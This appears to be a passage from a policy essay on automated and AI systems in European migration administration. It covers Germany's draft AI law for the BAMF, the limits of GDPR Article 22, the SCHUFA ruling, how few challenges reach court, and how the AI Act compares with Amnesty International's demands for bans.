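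The staff shortage is real, but the claim that numbers are rising is doubtful for asylum. *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns* (Welfens, Flesch and Quante, 2026) notes that first-time asylum applications fell from 330,000 in 2023 to roughly 130,000 in 2025. It also objects that the bill lists no alternatives or additional costs, although new systems require training and equipment.

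The monitoring power comes closest to what DIAS does. In *Automatisiert ins Risiko*, Köver and Biselli (2026) quote sample questions from the government's explanation of the bill, including whether people with certain names typically come from a certain region. A name would then serve as a clue to origin, as a dialect does now, with similar problems, because families move and the same names occur in different countries. Another sample question is whether the authorities reject people with certain characteristics especially often. The answer could reveal discrimination by the authorities, or they could use it to decide whom to suspect.

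The bill is meant to prevent the second use, but the cabinet weakened the rule. The interior ministry's June draft barred officials from using monitoring results to assess the behaviour, reliability or other characteristics of individuals. The cabinet version bars only "profiling" as defined in the GDPR, which means evaluating a person by automated processing. A case worker might learn from the monitoring that applicants from a certain town usually fail, and question the next one more harshly. The June draft would probably have forbidden this, but the cabinet version arguably doesn't.

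PRO ASYL, a refugee rights organisation, called on the ministry to withdraw the June draft. In its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), PRO ASYL mainly objects that the draft permits almost any kind of AI without specifying what the authorities will use it for. The draft doesn't even exclude systems that keep learning while in use. PRO ASYL wants independent reviewers to examine each planned system first, and parliament to legislate only for those that pass. It also considers the ban on discriminatory algorithms too weak, because the draft only requires the authorities to ensure that none develop. The cabinet version kept that approach.

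PRO ASYL also objects to the bill's rule on intimate information, which forbids processing when there are signs that it would produce *exclusively* findings about the core of a person's private life. It argues that asylum files usually mix such information with other facts, so the ban would rarely apply. Under the cabinet version, officials may not use intimate findings that turn up anyway and must delete them. This offers some protection, but only after the software has gone through the material.

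At a hearing of the Bundestag's interior committee on 23 November, experts' views on the bill ranged from clear approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zu KI in der Migrationsverwaltung umstritten* (2026). MiGAZIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (2026) reports that Joscha Rasch of Hesse's interior ministry considered training AI on existing data essential for faster and more uniform decisions. Franziska Görlitz of the GFF found the proposed powers disproportionate and noted that the authorities' data include information from phone searches. The computer scientist Alexander Steen warned that deleting the training data may not be enough, because researchers have recovered names and other personal details from trained language models.

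Yana Gospodinova of the Catholic charity Caritas argued that an AI trained mainly on past decisions could repeat their errors. In the first half of 2026, 5,338 people whom the BAMF had rejected later received protection, 3,529 of them through the courts and the rest because the office changed its own decision. Not all of the original decisions were necessarily wrong, since conditions in a country can change during an appeal. But a system that learned only from the original decisions would treat all of these rejections as correct, and it would score well in tests that measure agreement with those decisions. Caritas therefore rejects agreement with earlier decisions as a measure of quality.

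The Bundestag had scheduled a 20-minute debate for the bill's first reading on 8 October, according to *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (Hausding, 2026). By 26 November, three days after the hearing, the Bundestag had not passed the bill.

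## Legal safeguards and their gaps

The German government promises that only officials will make decisions under its new bill. That promise matters legally because Article 22, the GDPR's main rule on automated decisions, covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Penner expected little from the rule when she examined it in her chapter for AlgorithmWatch, about six months after the GDPR began to apply.

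### Article 22 and the officer who follows a warning

Penner reads Article 22 as applying only to decisions that are fully automated, use personal data, and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. She concludes that the rule will probably apply only "in the rarest of cases", and that authorities may keep using systems that prepare or recommend decisions for humans to make.

That conclusion is her own, but her point about harm to groups comes partly from critics she cites, who note that the GDPR protects individuals and gives outsiders no way to examine a system in depth. If software picked out travellers from one city twice as often as other travellers, each of them could ask for their own data, but one person's data would not reveal the pattern.

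Suppose a border officer sees a red warning beside a traveller's name and refuses her entry without looking at anything else. The software used her passport details and travel history, so the decision rests on personal data. It also has legal effects, since the EU data protection authorities' guidelines give refusal of entry as an example. If the officer had only sent her for a longer inspection, the legal effect would be less clear. But an officer formally made the decision, so on Penner's reading it wasn't fully automated and Article 22 doesn't apply.

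The guidelines, last revised in February 2018, are more favourable to the traveller. As Palmiotto explains, they require a person with the authority and competence to change the outcome, who considers all the relevant data. An officer who merely obeys the warning doesn't meet that standard. Penner cites the guidelines on what counts as a significant effect but leaves out this part, so her first condition is a little too strict.

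The traveller would still have to show that the officer considered nothing else. Courts and data protection authorities look for clues in staff training, reporting lines and internal procedures, which she can't see. Even if she succeeded, Article 22 lets governments authorise automated decisions by law if the law includes safeguards. If the authority was using her data to fight crime, a separate police directive with weaker rights to information might apply.

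### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice broadened the scope of Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and SCHUFA could say that the bank had made the decision. The Court held in case C-634/21 that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her one for a decision it hadn't made, and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated.

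Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a red warning at the border could itself count as the decision, even though an officer acted on it. Penner's "rarest of cases" would then be too pessimistic. But Palmiotto considers SCHUFA an unusually clear case, because the evidence showed that the bank had no real discretion. It will be harder to prove that a score played the "determining role" where officials also have documents and an interview to consider. An asylum applicant would struggle to prove this about a DIAS result, because even the BAMF can't state precisely how much weight the result carries.

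Palmiotto also finds that the clear cases of full automation in migration are approvals. Examples are the planned ETIAS authorisation for applicants without hits and Norway's automated approval of some family immigration and citizenship applications. Article 22 covers these decisions because, unlike the police directive, it applies even when the effect isn't adverse. Its protection is therefore clearest for approved applicants and weakest for people whom an official turned away on the basis of an automated recommendation.

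### Triage, suspicion and evidence

Derya Ozkul says in Context's *Q&A* that no country automates the asylum decision itself, which is a good answer to the claim that algorithms already grant or refuse asylum. But it doesn't show how far officials rely on the tools used around that decision. It also doesn't cover visas, residence permits and travel authorisations, or anything that software triggers before a decision. Ozkul also worries that automated interview summaries could miss nuances and lead to wrongful rejections and longer appeals.

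Palmiotto therefore asks what exactly the software automates, and for what purpose. Drawing on Ozkul's survey, she distinguishes three uses: triage, suspicion and evidence.

Triage means sorting cases among officials. Britain used it after Brexit, when EU citizens had to apply to stay. The authorities had received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023. Software assigned the more complex cases to more senior staff. A sorting mistake may do little harm, since an official can pass the case on.

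Since 2019 the British Home Office has used software to detect sham marriages. It rates couples who want to marry as green or red, based partly on the age difference between the partners. A red rating can lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days. Because an official orders these measures, Article 22 doesn't apply, but the couple suffer the intrusion even if the authorities eventually let them marry.

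Automated evidence helps to prove a fact. Canadian authorities withdrew refugee status from two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, mainly because facial recognition software had matched them to photographs of Kenyan citizens. The sisters pointed to research showing that such software misidentifies Black women more often. DIAS and phone reports are also automated evidence.

The label matters because authorities tend to choose the mildest one. From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and said the tool was used "to allocate applications, not to decide them". The tool was automated suspicion rather than the triage this description suggests, because applicants of certain nationalities faced more scrutiny, longer waits and more refusals. The Home Office dropped it before a court could hear the case against it.

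The taxonomy is useful because it points to law outside the GDPR. If a dialect result is evidence, EU law gives the applicant a right to know about it and comment on it before the authority decides, however many people were involved. For suspicion, Palmiotto cites three rulings on the automated screening of air passengers and of phone and internet data. The Court required the criteria to be reliable, specific and non-discriminatory, and required a person to re-examine every hit before an authority acts against anyone. In one ruling, it added that states must give their staff the means to do this. The Court set these requirements without asking whether the decisions were "solely automated". Penner's doubts about Article 22 are therefore fairly well founded, but they don't mean that people have no legal protection.

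### Why few cases reach a court

These rights are hard to use. In *Climbing a Wall*, Palmiotto and Ozkul studied challenges to five systems: phone analysis in Germany and Britain, GPS tagging of migrants in Britain, and two Greek projects, one for surveillance in reception centres and one for monitoring social media. They interviewed only three people closely involved, but the three described similar obstacles.

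The right to an explanation of automated decisions has had little effect so far, because authorities say that a case worker makes the decision. In Britain, a tool helps officials decide whether a migrant should keep wearing an electronic tag. When the campaign group Privacy International asked for an explanation, the Home Office denied having used the tool in the cases before the courts. It also removed tags promptly when people sued, so several cases never reached a hearing.

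Ordinary rights of access worked better. Tagged migrants obtained spreadsheets of their recorded locations. Privacy International asked one client whether he had really been at each location in his data, and they found errors. But people must be willing to request their data, and asylum seekers often fear that a complaint will count against them. Anna Biselli, the journalist who investigated the BAMF's phone searches, found that applicants didn't want her to quote them even under another name.

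Several of the challenges still succeeded. In 2024 the Greek data protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000 over the surveillance systems, for failings including incomplete risk assessments and poor cooperation. The British authority found that the tagging had broken data protection law, and GFF won its case over phone searches in Germany. All three cases relied on rules about how authorities handle data, and none required proof that a computer had made the decision alone. The GDPR is therefore more useful to migrants than Article 22 alone suggests. But the Greek ruling took more than two years, and people in the camps risked deportation in the meantime.

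### What AlgorithmWatch recommended in 2019

The 2019 report anticipated some of this. Its recommendations are the collective position of AlgorithmWatch and its partners rather than Penner's own. Few of them mention borders, but five are clearly relevant to them.

One proposal is to judge the whole system, including why an authority wants it and whether the authority could solve the problem another way. Another is to build enough expertise in public administration for authorities to develop systems themselves, or at least supervise the companies that do. To build this expertise, the report proposes public research institutions that train and advise civil servants. The BAMF's case workers would be obvious candidates for this training.

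According to the report, probably few oversight bodies can examine modern systems for bias, and governments should invest in these bodies. It adds that parliaments and courts, which have to oversee how governments use such systems, also need help. The delays in Greece suggest that this was sound advice, although one of Palmiotto and Ozkul's interviewees thought that more money alone wouldn't make the process quick.

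The advice to look beyond data protection rests on an example from policing. Police can use software to send more patrols to a neighbourhood without using anyone's personal data, so the GDPR doesn't apply, and no individual can easily claim discrimination. Forecasts of where migrants will try to cross a border raise the same difficulty. In her own chapter, Penner mentions a possible model in the EU's rules on automated financial trading, which require firms to keep records of their trading algorithms for at least five years. Similar records at a border would help a traveller find out, long afterwards, why the software had flagged her.

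Finally, the report recommends that civil liberties organisations take part in setting criteria for design and audits. Governments may say that they have consulted "civil society" when they have heard only from academics and think tanks. The report does not recommend banning any technology.

### What the AI Act bans and what it regulates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk". Developers of high-risk systems must meet standards for data quality, documentation and human oversight, and in most cases they check their own compliance.

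Since February 2025 the Act has banned employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't ban this at borders, where it classes "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk. A system like iBorderCtrl could therefore be lawful if it met the Act's standards for high-risk systems and another law provided the legal basis that the project's developers said was missing.

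The Act also bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Software that estimates whether a traveller poses a security, health or irregular migration risk is only classed as high-risk. Some of this software may fall outside the Act altogether, because a program that only applies rules written by people may not count as AI. This could apply to the ETIAS risk indicators, depending on how the EU builds them, and is one reason Alfter and her co-authors avoided the term "AI".

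Tools that help officials examine asylum, visa or residence applications, including tools that assess the reliability of evidence, are high-risk too, and this appears to cover DIAS. A developer can avoid the label by showing that a system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The BAMF might argue that DIAS merely prepares the interview. But systems that profile people don't qualify for the exception, and estimating someone's origin from their voice probably counts as profiling. Palmiotto worries that the exception is based on the assumption that fundamental rights are safe whenever a system plays only a small role in the decision.

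Unlike Article 22, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an official relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly harms them. The official has to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. This partly closes the gap that Penner identified, because the right applies even when a person made the decision.

Migration authorities get several exceptions, however. They enter their high-risk systems in a part of the EU register that the public can't see, so applicants may not know there is a system to ask about. Normally two people must confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate. AI components of the large EU databases, including EES and ETIAS, have until the end of 2030 to comply if they enter service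 before 2 August 2027.

Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The rules for systems in listed fields such as migration will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also added two bans, described in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by Slovenia's regulator AKOS, but they concern intimate images and child abuse material, not migration. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

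### Regulation or bans

By 2025 AlgorithmWatch, though not necessarily Penner, was supporting much tougher demands than in its 2019 report. AlgorithmWatch, Privacy International and two other organisations helped draft Amnesty International's *Advocacy Briefing for Defending the Rights of Refugees, Asylum Seekers, and Migrants* (2025). AlgorithmWatch also translated the briefing into German as *Advocacy-Briefing* (2026).

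It separates technologies that states should ban from those they may use under strict rules. The bans go well beyond the AI Act:

| Use | AI Act | Amnesty International |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detection at borders | High-risk | Ban |
| Scoring travellers for security or migration risk | High-risk | Ban |
| Facial recognition on recorded footage | High-risk | Ban |
| Forecasting where irregular migration will occur | Not on the high-risk list for migration | Ban |
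| Other tools for examining asylum claims | High-risk, with exceptions | Strict rules |

The briefing also calls for a ban on the mass merging of personal data, including exchanges between migration and police authorities. The ban would rule out much of what the EU's linked databases are for.

Before deploying any other system, states would have to show that it is legal, necessary and proportionate, and look for less intrusive alternatives. They would publish their risk assessments and list their systems in a public database, with no blanket exemption for national security. Once a system was in use, they would have to tell people whenever AI supported a decision about them and how much it had influenced the outcome. People could then seek a remedy without endangering their asylum claims, and public interest organisations could sue on their own initiative. These rules would remove several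 of the obstacles that Palmiotto and Ozkul describe.

One of the briefing's demands is that people be able to refuse or withdraw consent to the use of their data without pressure. This is hard to picture at a border, where travellers who need to enter and applicants who need protection are hardly free to refuse.

Authorities defend these systems as efficient and consistent. iBorderCtrl's developers wanted to reduce border guards' workload and "subjective control". Guards do differ in their judgement and get tired, and an applicant's fate shouldn't depend on which office handles the case. Long waits also harm people, and Ozkul told Context that it is good for governments to look for ways to decide faster.

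This argument is strongest for British-style triage, where software distributes a huge number of applications and a wrong assignment is easy to correct. It is much weaker for lie detection, because a tool that misreads nervous people will do so at every crossing point. A ban on lie detection seems justified, at least until someone shows that the method works.

A ban on all risk scoring is harder to judge. Amnesty International argues that such systems are inherently discriminatory because they judge people by things they can't control, and the British visa tool supports this. But officers without software also act on nationality and appearance, and they may leave no record of it. Outsiders can at least audit a written rule, provided they can see it. The Home Office never released the full details of its visa tool, and because the AI Act's register of such tools is not public, applicants in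 the EU may not even learn that one exists.
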